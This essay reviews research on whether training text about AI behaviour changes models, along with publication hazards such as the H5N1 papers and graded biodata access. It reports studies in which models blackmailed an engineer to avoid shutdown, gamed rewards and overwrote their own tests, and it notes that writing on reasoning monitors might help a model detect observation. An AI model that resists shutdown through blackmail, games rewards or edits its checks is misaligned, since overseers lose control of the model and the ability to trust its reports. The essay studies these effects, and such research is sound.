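*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, though no user had asked them to. If models behave this way partly because they have read about machines that do, then text can affect what a model tends to do as well as what it knows.

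### Documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in a 2025 Anthropic experiment on *reward hacking*, which means gaming the measure of success without doing what the user wanted. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they had a model write documents about two fictional worlds, one where Anthropic's model Claude always games its rewards when it can and one where it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

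The researchers trained several pretrained models on either 150 million tokens of text about cheating or 92 million about honesty. They gave the models tasks that included a temptation to cheat, such as writing a highly favourable review of a phone from its specifications. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the documents about cheating, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on those about honesty. For a separate model, Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent with the documents about cheating and fell to 2.9 percent with those about honesty. One of the other models showed no rise after training on the documents about cheating, and the researchers don't know why.

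Serious cheating was much rarer. After light further training, the Haiku model that had read about cheating tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model that hadn't. More realistic training as an assistant reduced the rate to about zero, though small increases in milder reward hacking remained. Hu and colleagues warn that putting so many of the documents together at the end of training made them artificially prominent.

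### Stories about misbehaving machines

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Others also trained on synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI behaved well or badly. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

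The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. The researchers had written training documents about similar situations for about two-thirds of the questions and none for the rest. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any training as assistants.

| What the model read | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
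|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% |

The increase from 45 to 51 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are close to the 50 percent expected from random choice, and nothing changed on the questions without similar documents. The result for the model given text about bad behaviour at the end of training is more convincing, because that model chose the bad action far more often than chance on both sets of questions. The best evidence about ordinary text is the drop to 31 and 22 percent when the researchers removed it. However, they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be random variation in training.

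All the models then received the same assistant training, which changed their ranking. On the questions with similar documents, the model trained on ordinary text now chose badly 35 percent of the time, and the one trained without text about AI did so 31 percent of the time. The rate was 27 percent for the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout, and 46 percent for the one that received such text only at the end. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

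Models trained only on fiction improved much less than models trained on short documents about specific dilemmas. For the fiction, the researchers added kindly AI characters to out-of-copyright novels, such as an AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. One possible reason for the difference is that most of a story is plot and scenery. Another is that small models can't apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a decision about deceiving their developers.

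### Attempts to repeat the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the idea on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between pretraining and training as an assistant. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

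On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. So the effect appeared mainly where the test resembled the training documents, which is a serious problem for the claim that stories about bad AI make real systems behave badly.

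Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success when they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written principles for its models, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers think the model probably got its expectations of AI behaviour from science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the prompt gave the AI another name, as if it were continuing a story about another machine. But they didn't train a model without science fiction, and the admirable stories could have helped even if science fiction hadn't caused the problem.

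Such effects can also be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-dealing charter, even when doing so costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest choice also complied with the charter. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit.

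A model may also copy human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on stories with helpful endings gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the conversations with insults.

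The model copied some characters more than others. When researchers trained it on stories that gave helpful characters one odd habit and dismissive characters another, the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. When they told it to be unhelpful, it showed the dismissive characters' habit instead. This looks like the way people identify with characters, though the cause may be quite different. The stories were also far more uniform than real fiction, and the model was trained on nothing else during that stage.

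These experiments show that text can change a model's behaviour, especially when developers concentrate it late in training. They give much weaker evidence that novels and films scattered through an ordinary corpus change how a finished assistant behaves.

### Behaviour without a method

None of this shows that fiction teaches a model a workable method of attack. Hu and colleagues' code-overwriting test included comments that pointed out the weakness, so the model didn't need to learn about it from the documents. Tice and colleagues wrote out both actions in their questions, so the model only had to pick a letter, and they say they measured "propensities rather than execution". In *Story Imprinting*, the test conversations covered situations that weren't in any of the stories, so the model must have got its knowledge of what would do harm from elsewhere.

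Fiction is also an unreliable source of technique. A poisoning in a novel has to be believable but not necessarily correct, and training makes a model better at predicting the text either way. A thriller that did contain an accurate method would matter as much as any other document that described it. To find out whether such stories give models new abilities, researchers would have to train models with and without them and compare what the models can do.

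Writing about AI itself is a possible exception, because it can describe methods that a model could use. For example, Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help a model work out when someone is watching. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers on how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, since a model trained without them might be less able and less inclined to do so. They haven't tested either effect. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, draws on the reward-hacking experiment to argue for more caution in public. According to an automatic summary beneath it, the post advises against open discussion only if a threat is especially novel, hard to think of or catastrophic.

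### Two risks from one publication

Someone deciding whether to publish an attack description has to consider human readers and future models separately. A rough way to add up the risks is

extra attacks = R × p + Q × Δ

R is the number of people who read the description, and p is the chance that one of them carries out an attack because of it. Q is the number of people who already want to attack and ask a model for help. Δ is how much their chance of success rises because the description was in the model's training data.

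Suppose a million people read a newspaper story about the Harlow safe, and one in a million opens a safe as a result. Suppose also that 50 would-be burglars ask a model for help, and the story raises their chance of success by two percentage points. Each route then leads to one extra burglary. If the editor moves the story to an inside page with a tenth of the readers, the first figure drops to 0.1 and the second stays at 1, because the text is still on the web. If the developer filters the story out of the corpus, the second drops to zero and the first stays at 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

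A less prominent story will also be retold less often, which may help a little to keep the method out of models. Leaving out the critical detail works against both human imitation and model learning, provided nobody else publishes it. Guidelines on reporting suicide already recommend this. Journalists usually lose little by omitting the detail, but scientists may lose the part of a paper that lets others check the work.

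The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* names some of these risks. An *information hazard* is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguishes *data hazards*, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, from *idea hazards*, which come from a general idea even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something that people could already have known. Al-Zawahiri's memo about Western warnings describes an attention hazard, if his account is true.

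Filtering a corpus mainly addresses data hazards. It doesn't address attention hazards, because a filter can't stop people from noticing a weapon that politicians keep discussing. Bostrom wrote before modern language models. His categories also don't settle whether to publish in a given case, because withholding information can do harm too.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. That December, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work.

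Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the results. Opponents doubted that the benefits were so immediate, and thought that even a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic outweighed them. Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012. The pause was initially planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

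One compromise would have been to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough, partly because of conflicting national and international laws. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March. It supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full within three months.

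The dispute was about human readers, and it shows how hard it is to withhold something without drawing attention to it. Two technical papers that few people outside virology would have read became international news. A developer who wanted to keep the findings out of a training corpus now would also have to remove much of the later discussion, because scientists have cited, summarised and argued about them ever since. A model trained without that discussion would be less useful to the people who watch for new flu strains.

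### Graded access to biological data

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 revives the compromise that failed in 2012, this time for AI. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and co-authors suggest five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open. Tighter controls would apply to a small share that could teach a model to predict or design dangerous traits in viruses, but researchers with a legitimate need could apply to use it.

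Data that a laboratory never releases openly is missing from every developer's corpus, whereas a filter protects only the models of the developer who uses it. Maiwald and colleagues' results with their narrowest protein filter suggest that controlling a small share of the data could be quite effective.

The proposal is much weaker for data that is already public, since anyone may have a copy. Many existing biological models also can't be withdrawn. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

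Controls would slow down honest scientists, probably most of all in small laboratories without staff to handle applications. In an epidemic, a delay of weeks could hold up work on a vaccine. Someone would also have to decide who counts as legitimate, across countries that don't trust one another. These burdens are easier to justify for new measurements of dangerous traits than for ordinary virus sequences, which doctors and vaccine makers use all the time.

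Graded access would work less well for software security, because the people who need to know about a flaw are too many to vet and the public patch often reveals the flaw.

### When everyone has already described it

Authors often defend publication by saying that the method is widely known and that one more document changes nothing. For models this is often right, because a model will learn a method described in 50,000 documents with or without another. The argument fails if the new document contains a detail that the others lack, or combines steps scattered across obscure papers. It also gets weaker if many authors rely on it at once. In the invented training run with the Harlow safe, five accounts had no lasting effect but 500 did, even though each of the 495 additional authors could have said, almost correctly, that their own account made no difference.

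The argument that one more description adds little when many already exist works less well for human readers, who respond more to prominence than to the number of documents. Everyone knew long before 2014 that a lorry could kill people, but another front-page story could still have done harm, even if thousands of pages on the subject already existed. An editor can reasonably decide that a widely known method is safe to leave in an archive, where models will find it, but still keep it out of the headline.
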